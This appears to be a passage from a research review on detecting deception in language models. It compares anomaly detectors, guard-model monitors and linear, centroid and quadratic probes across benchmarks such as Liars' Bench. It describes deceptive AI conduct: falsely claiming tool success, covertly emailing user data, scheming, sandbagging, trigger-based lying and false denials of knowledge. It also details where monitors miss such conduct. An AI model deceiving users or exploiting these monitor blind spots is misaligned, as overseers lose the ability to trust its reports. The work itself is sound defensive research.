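A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. This method's score is the number of active features that never appeared in the trusted data. A normalising flow is a reversible network that reshapes activations into a simple distribution, so researchers can calculate how probable each activation is. Johnston and colleagues also tried attribution, which estimates how much altering parts of the model's computation would change its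 preference for "Yes" over "No".

| Measure | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Count of new autoencoder features | – | 0.737 |
| Normalising flow, probability | – | 0.581 |
| Normalising flow, then Mahalanobis distance | – | 0.737 |
| Attribution, then local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

Apart from the flow's probability score, the methods based on activations had similar averages and tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks and layers. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those of the feature count, but only 0.60 with those of attribution.

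The task mattered much more, as the AUROCs for the local outlier factor on activations show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| City population | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.558 |

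Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on the hemisphere, science and implication tasks, so there was little to detect. Without these three tasks, its local outlier factor average in the first table would be about 0.84, close to Mistral's. But on city population, where both models had learned the difference, the detector worked only on Mistral. Attribution sometimes succeeded where activations failed, for example scoring 0.957 on Mistral's implication task.

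These detectors were probably not responding to whether answers were false. Bob's rule sometimes gives the correct answer, and the local outlier factor separated the two groups about as well on those questions (0.841 on Mistral and 0.763 on Llama) as on questions where Bob is wrong (0.807 and 0.768). On modular addition, Mistral's answers hardly differed between the groups, yet the detector scored 0.999. Flagging a correct answer is a false alarm for a lie detector, although one could argue that an answer reached by a bad rule deserves a flag even when it is right.

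Detection improved when Johnston and colleagues gave the detector unlabelled test data as well as trusted data. One method that uses both, quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. It averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Anomalies were common in that test data, and rare ones would add much less variation for the method to detect.

### Deception by assistants

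In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to real deception. They trained a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that excluded seven kinds of failure. They then added a distance score:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, d(x)$$

Here $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance from safe conversations, measured in the guard model's activations. The weight $\lambda$ is the largest value that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The guard model reads a finished conversation, so the detector has no access to the activations of the model that wrote it.

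Two of the seven failures involve deception about tools. In one, the assistant tries to create a playlist, gets an error message and tells the user that it succeeded. In the other, a user asks whether 17 is prime, and the assistant secretly emails the user's data to someone before answering. The table gives the share of failures that a 9-billion-parameter guard model caught when the cutoff flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

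| Failure | Guard model alone | With distance |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% |
| Average of all seven | 31.3% | 38.1% |

The distance score helped with every type of failure, but it still missed nearly all the deception about tools. Labelled examples of a related failure helped far more. When Feng and colleagues added examples of hidden tool use to the guard model's training data, the model caught 28.4% of the false claims about tools without a distance score.

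They also tried perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. It improved the average to 36.3% but caught only 0.1% of each kind of deception about tools. A false report of success may contain only a few surprising words, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes them.

### Harmless novelty

The main objection to distance-based detection is that new topics, languages and formats also move activations away from the trusted data. Feng and colleagues measured this by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with Mahalanobis distance added, it flagged 98.4%. The same cutoff caught 2.7% of false claims about tools.

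Even a modest number of unfamiliar but harmless answers can make most of such a detector's alarms false. Suppose it receives 9,000 familiar honest answers, 990 harmless ones in Swahili and 10 lies, and catches half the lies. At these rates it raises about 1,069 alarms, of which only 5 are for lies.

New topics can cause the same problem. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, fitted detectors to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and tested them on harmful content, such as hate speech and responses to adversarial attacks. One of the detectors had AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.937. When they added harmless text from two unfamiliar sources to the test, one about everyday situations and the other containing ordinary requests for help, its AUROCs fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On three models the AUROC was below 0.5, so the detector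 tended to rank safe text as more suspicious than harmful text.

The science questions in the quirky-model study may show the same effect on a smaller scale. More than 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the easy, trusted data, and more than 99% were "false" in the hard test data. Alice's truthful answers were therefore unfamiliar, while Bob's rule may have produced the familiar "true" more often. On these questions, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral averaged 0.464 across layers. But detection on Mistral still worked well on the city population questions, which had a similar imbalance.

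### Broader trusted data

The simplest way to reduce false alarms on harmless novelties is to have a person check them and add them to the trusted data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the average share of failures caught stayed about the same. This is easy to do for a known language, but someone would have to repeat it for every new language, topic and format. Accepting more variation as normal could also make lies in Swahili harder to catch. The experiment didn't test for that, because the failures in it were in English.

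### Distance in selected directions

Another reply is to ignore directions that have little to do with the behaviour of interest. The detector that Chen and colleagues tested on unfamiliar topics does a version of this. It converts activations into sparse-autoencoder features, groups the safe examples into clusters, and measures distance to the nearest cluster using only the features most often active in safe data. It averaged 0.904 on the five larger models, barely above 0.893 for ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Frequent features can still reflect the topic, which may be why the detector failed on harmless inputs on new topics.

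Chen and colleagues largely fixed the detector by using labelled examples. They rescaled the scores separately in each cluster $c$, replacing the distance $s(x)$ with $a_c s(x) + b_c$, and fitted the two constants using 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones. The AUROCs rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. Because it uses labelled harmful examples, this method is no longer pure novelty detection. Even 1% amounted to more than 600 harmful examples on Llama 3 8B, where a single cluster contained 60,372.

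The repair worked because harmful text and unfamiliar harmless text mostly fell in different clusters. A lie and an honest answer to the same question might well fall in the same cluster, where rescaling could only preserve or reverse their order.

Choosing directions by their relation to truth would be more relevant to lies. The 2023 method did this by measuring distance only in the outputs of truth probes, so a new topic would matter only if it changed those outputs. But Mallen and colleagues fitted and tested each detector on the same task, so their results don't show whether it would handle new topics. Some related evidence comes from the guard models, where Feng and colleagues found that distance added almost nothing when they measured it in a pretrained model's activations (an average of 32.1% of failures caught, against 31.3% without it). The improvement to 38.1% came from using activations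 that safety training had already shaped, the same ones in which harmless Swahili looked so unusual.

### Doing without activation distance

Measuring distance also fails when abnormal behaviour produces normal-looking activations, which attackers can arrange. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each one affects the model's loss (a measure of error) on trusted examples and on the output under test. If the losses rise and fall together, the output probably relies on the same mechanisms as the trusted behaviour. A weak correlation is a warning sign. The method detected several kinds of backdoor in language models with AUROCs of at least 0.98, including in models designed to hide them from activation-based detectors. In tests on vision models, it also flagged unfamiliar images, so it may still flag inputs that are new but harmless.

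This approach depends on the right mechanism producing the trusted behaviour. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model could always use a process that doesn't depend on what is true but gives correct answers whenever people can check them. For example, it might always work out which answer its supervisors would accept. On easy questions that would be the true answer, so the same process would produce both the trusted data and later falsehoods. A false answer to a hard question might then not look anomalous.

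## Linear, centroid and quadratic probes on the lie types of Liars' Bench

Most deception detectors learn from examples of lies, often lies that someone instructed a model to tell. Liars' Bench tests whether they also recognise lies that models tell for other reasons or about other subjects. Linear, quadratic and centroid probes have all failed on some of these lies. Centroid probes, which compare answers with class averages, are the simplest form of similarity-based detection. When a model falsely denies knowing something, probes have often scored honest answers as more deceptive than the lies.

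### The probe that most studies copy

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained the best-known instruction-pair probe. They applied the recipe described earlier, in which the same truncated statements follow an honest and a dishonest instruction, to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and fitted logistic regression to the activation $h_t$ of each token. To score an answer with $T$ tokens, the probe averages its token scores:

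$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(w^\top h_t + b\big)$$

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on scenarios very different from these statements. In one, the model plays a stock trader who has acted on an illegal tip and must report to a manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on questions about dangerous capabilities. A third uses short role-plays in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, but the researchers still considered the probe inadequate as a robust defence.

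They set the cutoff to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. Cooney and colleagues' corrected recall of 73.2% is for the role-play test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had noticed that small changes, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter recall. Al Zami and colleagues point out that the probe can also respond to scenarios that merely involve deception, which risks false alarms on honest answers.

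Instructing a model to be dishonest changes more than its honesty, and a probe can learn the other changes too. In a test by von Klinski and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered factual questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as characters such as a flat-earther. The instruction-pair probe separated the two sets of answers with an AUROC of 0.862, but the prompt alone was enough to identify the false answers. When they put both the true and false answers after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

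They suspect that the probe partly tracks whether an answer follows instructions. To check, they told the model to put the answer to a sum in square brackets, then compared the probe's scores for correct answers in round brackets and wrong answers in square brackets. The AUROC was 0.170, so the probe tended to score the correct answers as more deceptive than the wrong ones.

### Seven datasets and two dimensions

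Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, which sorts lies by subject and reason, to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and Gemma-3-27B. "Encouraged" lies follow from something in the prompt, such as an instruction, while "inherent" lies come from the model's own tendencies, such as reluctance to help with an attack. Al Zami and colleagues list five of the seven datasets for Llama:

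| Dataset | Subject of the lie | Reason | Lies / all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | the world | encouraged | 3,045 / 5,432 |
| Insider trading | the model itself | encouraged | 423 / 1,080 |
| Convincing game | the model itself | encouraged | 167 / 267 |
| Harm-pressure choice | the world | inherent | 134 / 2,134 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | the model itself | inherent | 139 / 2,139 |

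The other two datasets come from models that Kretschmar and colleagues fine-tuned to lie. In gender secret, the model knows the user's gender and denies it. In soft trigger, it answers falsely when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase.

In the convincing game, a user asks the model to choose between two descriptions of itself, such as selfish and supportive. The system prompt tells the model to lie or to convince the user of one description. An answer is a lie if it contradicts how the model describes itself without that instruction.

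Both harm-pressure datasets use multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security. In harm-pressure choice, the user says, for example, that the answer will help build a bioweapon, and the model must reply with one letter. The reply is a lie if the letter differs from the one the model picks in a neutral setting. In the harm-pressure knowledge report, the user announces a harmful plan and asks only whether the model knows the answer. If the model has shown that it knows the answer, saying that it doesn't is a lie.

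The labels for harm-pressure choice are open to doubt. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual safety refusals check the answers that the dataset marks as correct for Llama. It disagreed with the marked answer for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest responses. They are unsure how much this affects detector scores, but a good detector could score lower here because of mislabeled examples.

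A language model that read the transcripts was the best detector overall in the original tests. It couldn't identify false denials of knowledge, because a false denial and a true one can be the same sentence. Only a probe trained on the benchmark's own lies detected the false denials. On most datasets, the instruction-pair probes had a balanced accuracy close to 0.5 at the 1% cutoff.

The choice of layer explains some of these failures, but no layer fixes them all. Kretschmar and colleagues read Llama at layer 20, and Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe at layer 40:

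| Dataset | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | 0.45 | 0.52 |

Moving the probe to layer 40 removed the inversion on denied knowledge but created one on insider trading. Without labelled examples of both types, a researcher couldn't have known which layer to use. Despite the 0.94, the layer-40 probe flagged none of the dataset's 139 lies at the benchmark's cutoff.

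### Straight, averaged and curved boundaries

Moustafa and colleagues ran the closest existing comparison of linear and similarity-based detectors on these types. They trained the probes on the usual kind of benchmark data plus 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest assistant replies. In their main comparison, the added lies were fabrications. They tested the probes on four Liars' Bench datasets, using activations from Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth.

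Their mass-mean probe is the difference of means, so it ranks answers exactly as a nearest-prototype detector with ordinary distance would. Their quadratic probe, called a truncated polynomial classifier, adds products of pairs of coordinates:

$$f(h) = w^\top h + h^\top W h + b$$

The boundary can therefore curve, as it does for a Mahalanobis detector that gives each class its own covariance. These are the AUROCs at the deeper layer:

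| Probe | Convincing game | Gender secret | Harm-pressure choice | Denied knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Mass-mean (centroids) | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Logistic regression after a follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Ceiling, trained on the test dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

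Logistic regression averages 0.46, the quadratic probe 0.39 and the mass-mean (centroid) probe 0.36. The mass-mean probe beats logistic regression only on denied knowledge, 0.19 against 0.13, and that lead has no practical use because both rankings are backwards. Most of the mass-mean probe's deficit comes from the convincing game. At the shallower layer, the gap on that game was smaller (0.62 for mass-mean against 0.76 for logistic regression), and the averages were 0.46 for mass-mean and 0.49 for logistic regression.

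The way the probes scored answers puts the quadratic probe at a disadvantage. Moustafa and colleagues trained on individual tokens but tested on the average activation of each answer, $\bar h$. For a linear probe, the score of the average equals the average of the token scores. For a quadratic probe it doesn't:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t h_t^\top W h_t = \bar h^\top W \bar h + \text{Tr}(WC)$$

Here $C$ is the covariance of the token activations within the answer. Averaging first drops the last term, which removes any evidence in how the activations vary from token to token. A quadratic probe trained on averages might do better.

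The quadratic probe had a larger advantage on a different model, Gemma-2-27B. With all three DolusChat lie types in training, it averaged 0.56, compared with 0.50 for logistic regression and 0.46 for mass-mean. The advantage came mainly from denied knowledge, where the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and logistic regression 0.35. The quadratic probe therefore removed the inversion on this lie type but was still close to guessing. Replacing the activations with features from a sparse autoencoder didn't help, and lowered the average for logistic regression to 0.48.

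Some of these tests may involve one model reading another model's lies. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Liars' Bench has no convincing-game answers from Mistral, because Mistral didn't describe itself consistently enough to establish a belief. Gemma-2-27B isn't among the benchmark's four models. Moustafa and colleagues don't report collecting new answers, so they presumably ran their probes on Mistral's and Gemma 2's activations as those models read other models' text. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model that wrote it believes, and the activations of a model reading the answer don't necessarily contain that information.

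Differences of a few hundredths in the table mean little, since Moustafa and colleagues report no significance tests. For harm-pressure choice, the benchmark has 195 lies and 697 honest answers from Mistral, so sampling error alone would typically shift an AUROC by about 0.02. A different sample of 1,000 training examples would add variation. Testing only two depths also leaves out most of the model's layers, which matters because the results changed so much between layers 20 and 40 of Llama.

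Training on more lies of the same type might not help probes detect new types. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes small neural probes trained on instructed deception, which averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on that type and 0.67 on new ones. Raising the number of training answers from 100 to 3,000 lowered the AUROC by 0.12 for Llama on denied knowledge and by 0.16 for Mistral on harm-pressure choice, while scores on instructed deception kept rising.

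Moustafa and colleagues also didn't test metric learning. They didn't train an embedding, use Mahalanobis distance or match answers to their nearest neighbours. Their results are evidence against using unweighted class averages, but a learned metric could give those averages a different direction.

### The gap to the ceiling

Moustafa and colleagues computed the ceiling by training a new probe on half of each test dataset and testing it on the other half. For these probes, they asked the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in the answer "No", and recorded the activations at that point. The main probes use activations from the original response, so their gap to the ceiling reflects differences in both activations and training data.

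The follow-up row of the table avoids that problem because its probe uses the same activations as the ceiling but was trained on other data. The probe scored 0.12 on denied knowledge, where the ceiling was 0.95, and 0.29 on gender secret, where the ceiling was 1.00. The activations therefore contained information that a linear probe could use to separate the classes, but training on other lies produced a direction that ignored this information or used it with the wrong sign.

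The ceiling probe could use any difference between lies and honest answers in its dataset, so its performance doesn't show that the activations contain a general signal of lying. In gender secret, for instance, the two classes also differ in topic, as Al Zami and colleagues note, so a perfect score there may not reflect deception at all. The ceiling shows how well a probe can do with labelled examples of a lie type, which makes it more relevant to few-shot adaptation than to zero-shot transfer.

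### Inversion and ignorance

The probe's AUROC on gender secret is 0.56, so its score is almost unrelated to whether an answer is a lie. On denied knowledge the AUROC is 0.13, which means that lies usually score lower than honest answers. A reviewer who checked the highest-scoring answers first would find fewer lies there than one who picked answers at random.

A probe that scores lies below honest answers is easier to fix than one that barely separates them. Someone could label five random pairs, each with one lie and one honest answer, and reverse the probe if the honest answer scores higher in most of them. If the pairs are independent, this gives the right sign about 98% of the time, which raises the AUROC to 0.87. On gender secret, the AUROC is only 0.56 even with the right sign. Reversing the probe for every type of lie would lower the convincing-game score from 0.84 to 0.16, so the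 correction requires knowing which type of lie is being tested.

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents false denials in the opposite way from fabrications. The scores alone don't establish this, because a probe can also invert if it has learned something that merely accompanied lying in its training data, like the guarded wording in the earlier example. Von Klinski and colleagues found a clear case of this in a probe trained on DolusChat, which scored 0.901 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, but 0.032 when the correct answer broke a formatting instruction.

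Nearly all the lies in this dataset deny knowledge, so the probe may have been responding to the wording of denials, but that can't fully explain its AUROC of 0.13 on Mistral. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* reports that all 697 of Mistral's lies are denials, as are 1,073 of its 1,661 honest answers. A probe that responded only to whether an answer was a denial would score the lies and those 1,073 honest answers equally, so its AUROC couldn't fall below 0.32. If Moustafa and colleagues used these answers, their probe must also have tended to rank sincere denials above false ones. It may have been responding to how familiar the question was, but nobody has tested this.

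Denied knowledge doesn't always cause inversion. The small neural probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.56 on it for Llama, 0.68 for Mistral and 0.87 for Qwen. These probes read several layers as well as the text and token probabilities, so it isn't clear which change prevented inversion.

### Changing the lies in the training data

Moustafa and colleagues also trained logistic regression on different types of DolusChat lies. A fabrication states something false, an omission leaves out something important, and an exaggeration overstates the truth. The best training data depended on both the test and the layer:

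| Test dataset | Best at 20% depth | Best at 66% depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | exaggerations | fabrications |
| Gender secret | no DolusChat lies | no DolusChat lies |
| Harm-pressure choice | fabrications | omissions |
| Denied knowledge | omissions | omissions |

Probes trained on omissions did best on denied knowledge at both depths. At the shallower depth, that result was strong enough to give them the highest average. This makes sense, because a model that falsely says it doesn't know is withholding information. The inversion therefore depends partly on which lies the probe was trained on.

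The rest of the table is harder to interpret because, with five training sets, four tests and two depths, some training sets will come out best by chance. Adding no DolusChat lies worked best on gender secret, so extra types can hurt, and a mixture of all three was never best. Moustafa and colleagues propose separate probes for different contexts and a mechanism that chooses between them. This is close to the approach of Natarajan and colleagues, who match probes to types of deception.

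### Deception without a false statement

Every lie in Liars' Bench contradicts the model's own beliefs, but a speaker can also deceive with true statements. In *Bronston v. United States*, an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

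*Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested whether small language models can mislead without saying anything false, and whether truth probes detect it. Each of the 97 questions had an honest answer, a false answer, and a misleading answer that was not false. Berger took either the honest or the false answer from an existing dataset of true and false statements and wrote the other two. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey.

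When told to deceive without lying and given two worked examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral-7B chose it for only 22, fewer than expected by chance. Without the examples, Gemma chose it for 50, Llama for 34 and Mistral for 16. The models only had to pick an answer from a list, so this shows that two of them can recognise a misleading truth, but not that they would think of one.

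Berger then trained linear truth probes on 6,217 other statements. For each model, the probes used logistic regression on the ten most informative attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to predict whether a statement was true. Berger trained one version on bare statements and the other on the same statements written as answers to questions in a short dialogue, then tested each version in the format used to train it. The table gives the share of answers each probe flagged as false.

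| Model and format | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, bare statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, bare statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, bare statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The bare-statement probes missed about half of the misleading truths, and the half they flagged shouldn't count as detections. Without the question about hippopotamuses, the sentence about predators is true and not misleading, so flagging it is a false positive for a truth probe.

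The dialogue results look better. All three probes flagged more misleading truths and fewer honest answers, and Berger suggests that they may have picked up something about deceptiveness as well as truth. But many of the misleading answers also fail to answer the question, and the experiment had no honest but irrelevant answers for comparison, so the probes might just be flagging irrelevance. Mistral's figures deserve the least weight, since its probes were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary true and false statements.

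The prompts in the probe test contained no instruction to deceive, so the models had no deceptive goal for a probe to find. An instruction-pair probe might therefore do better on misleading truths that a model chooses in order to deceive, but Berger didn't test one. Berger instead proposes comparing what the model represents the listener as believing with what the model itself represents as true. Bronston's answer, though true, would then count as deceptive because it was likely to create a false belief.

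## Similarity to role-played liars, and lies worded like honest answers

The probes tested on Liars' Bench learned from text labelled as honest or deceptive. Researchers can instead have the model play honest and dishonest characters, record its activations in each role, and check which set the activations for a new answer resemble more. On three of the benchmark's four models, a detector built this way transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset. But it succeeded partly by recognising how some lies are worded, and it did much worse when a lie and an honest answer were the same sentence.

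### Characters as reference points

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, a model that deceives its user may be acting partly like a deceptive character, and its activations may show this. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes how to get a vector for a character by instructing the model to act as that character and measuring its activations while it responds.

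Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, turned this into a deception detector. They chose eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. The model answered ten questions as each character, under two versions of the instructions. One question was about whether to mention serious risks that a favourable summary had left out. Averaging the activations over a character's answers gives its vector $v_p$, and the detector's direction is the difference between the two group averages:

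$$d = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D} v_p - \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p\in H} v_p, \qquad s(z) = d^\top z$$

Here $D$ and $H$ are the deceptive and honest characters, and $z$ is the average activation of the answer under test. This score ranks answers exactly as a nearest-prototype detector does when the group averages are the prototypes, so it is also a linear probe. Its training data sets it apart, because the labels belong to the characters and the detector needs no labelled lies from the datasets used to test it.

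Mahadik and Skapars also computed principal components, the directions along which the character vectors vary most. They used the first component as a score, and the first three as "persona coordinates" on which to train logistic regression. (Yoo and Skapars also restrict a probe to a few components, but take them from the training dataset.)

On Llama-3.2-3B, the first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, with the default assistant close to the honest group. Both this component and the direction $d$ transferred to five deception datasets without further training. Logistic regression on the three coordinates did better than logistic regression on the full activations for most pairs of training and test datasets. Using the three coordinates helped most where the full-activation probe transferred badly, and sometimes hurt when the training and test data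 came from the same dataset. Repeating the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave broadly similar results. The smallest test set had only 40 answers, few enough for chance to shift an AUROC near 0.5 by about 0.09, so the pattern across pairs is better evidence than the result for any one pair.

Role-played lies may not resemble real ones. Smith and colleagues point out that a model playing a deceiver may have no deceptive intent to detect. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model encodes the same trait differently depending on the character it is playing, so a direction taken from role-play might not fit lies the model tells as the Assistant.

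### More characters and larger models

Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt the detector for Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on the denied-knowledge dataset in Liars' Bench. At layer 20, it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies (AUROC 0.148). At layer 40, it did slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.593). The original deceptive characters mislead by controlling what they disclose, whereas most of the lies in this dataset deny knowing something.

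They therefore added ten characters. Four know the answer but claim not to, such as a "feigned novice" and an "amnesiac witness". Three don't know the answer and admit it, and three know the answer and give it. Every character answered 30 questions under five versions of its instructions, and another language model judged how clearly each answer played the role. On Llama, 3,599 of 5,250 answers passed. The extended detector compares the average of 12 deceptive characters with the average of 13 honest ones.

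The table gives each detector's average AUROC at each model's middle layer, after fitting on one dataset and testing on the others. For a single direction such as $d$, the fitting dataset determines only the sign.

| Detector | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on full activations | 0.732 | 0.559 | 0.716 | 0.746 |
| Original characters, three coordinates | 0.639 | 0.476 | 0.760 | 0.863 |
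| Original characters, one direction | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Extended characters, one direction | 0.916 | 0.453 | 0.810 | 0.921 |

The extended direction beats the ordinary probe on every model except Qwen, but the ordinary probe is a weak baseline because it was trained on only one kind of lie. On Llama, a probe trained on all the other datasets together averaged 0.850, and without denied knowledge it scored about the same as the extended direction (0.915 against 0.917). In that comparison, role-play did about as well as labelled lies of several kinds, which is useful when such labels aren't available.

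The choice of layer also matters. The extended direction beat the single-dataset probe at all 16 depths tested on Llama, but at only nine on Mistral, seven on Gemma and six on Qwen. On Gemma it scored 0.921 at the middle layer and 0.425 three layers earlier. Al Zami and colleagues fixed the middle layer in advance, so they didn't pick it for its high score. But someone using the method on a new model couldn't be sure of choosing a good layer.

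Poor role-playing does not seem to explain why the extended direction failed on Qwen. The judge first rated only 28% of Qwen's answers as fully in character, compared with 68% or more for the other models. Al Zami and colleagues raised the share to 69% by moving the role instructions into the user's message and telling Qwen to stay in character, but the extended direction still scored only 0.469. Most of the problem came from the denied-knowledge dataset, where the direction tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Without that dataset it scored 0.674, above the ordinary probe's 0.608. The cause of this reversal on Qwen is still unknown.

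### Random directions and random characters

A high AUROC on one dataset can be weaker evidence than it seems, because a random direction can also separate two groups of answers. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on the same answers as each detector. On denied knowledge at Llama's layer 40, the middle 95% of the random directions' AUROCs extended up to 0.926.

A rough calculation shows how it can be so wide. Suppose lies and honest answers form Gaussian clusters with the same covariance $\Sigma$, spread over many dimensions, and $\delta$ is the difference between their averages. For a random direction,

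$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{g\,\|\delta\|}{\sqrt{2\,\text{Tr}\,\Sigma}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $g$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The number of dimensions cancels out. If the two averages are as far apart as a typical answer is from its own average, so that $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\text{Tr}\,\Sigma}$, one random direction in 40 scores above 0.917. Two groups of answers with obviously different wording could easily be that far apart.

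Comparing against random directions can't show whether the choice of characters matters, so Al Zami and colleagues also drew 35 characters at random from those released with *The Assistant Axis*. They processed these the same way and repeatedly split them into arbitrary "deceptive" and "honest" groups. The extended direction's transfer score of 0.916 was well above the 97.5th percentile for these splits, 0.828. It also scored higher on a separate set of Llama's lies (0.977 against 0.955). Choosing characters for their honesty or dishonesty therefore helped.

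The evidence for the ten added characters is weaker. They raised the average AUROC over Llama's five Liars' Bench datasets by 0.101, but about one in six random additions to a random set of characters raised it by as much. They were meant to improve detection on the denied-knowledge dataset, but the extended direction's AUROC there, 0.912, was within the range for random characters.

Another comparison casts doubt on whether the detector responds to deception itself. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer and a yes-man, and five blunt ones, such as a critic, none of them designed as a deceiver. With denied knowledge excluded, this direction transferred better on Llama than the extended direction did, scoring 0.936 against 0.917.

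### When the lie and the honest answer are the same sentence

On Llama's denied-knowledge dataset, a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916, because it picks out 125 of the 139 lies (89.9%) but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers (6.75%). For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is halfway between 0.5 and 0.5 plus the difference in those rates:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.899 - 0.0675}{2} \approx 0.916$$

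The extended direction scored 0.912, no better than this rule. A direction built from the ten new characters alone behaved almost exactly like the rule. At the benchmark's usual cutoff, it flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

To remove the effect of wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The activations for these identical replies can still differ because each token's activation also depends on the text before it, including the question. On these replies, the extended direction scored 0.721 and the original direction scored 0.715, both within the random range, which reached 0.733.

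They repeated the test on the other models, using a fixed reply for Qwen and a fixed opening sentence for Gemma. The knowledge direction in the last row is a separate detector, explained below.

| | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies / honest answers | 78 / 112 | 494 / 729 | 435 / 128 | 34 / 85 |
| Top of the random range | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Original characters | 0.715 | 0.784 | 0.504 | 0.484 |
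| Extended characters | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.518 | 0.624 |
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.779 | 0.766 | 0.543 | 0.481 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |

The only character direction that clearly beat the random range was the original one, on Mistral. The ordinary instruction-pair probe beat the range on both Llama and Mistral. So the activations of those two models contain a usable difference between true and false denials, but similarity to role-played liars mostly fails to detect it.

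Detectors can do far better on identical denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained larger probes on FIBS, their dataset of known falsehoods, and tested them on two fine-tuned models that both deny having the same hidden goal, one of them falsely. A probe that uses activations from several layers and many tokens separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

### A direction for what the model knows

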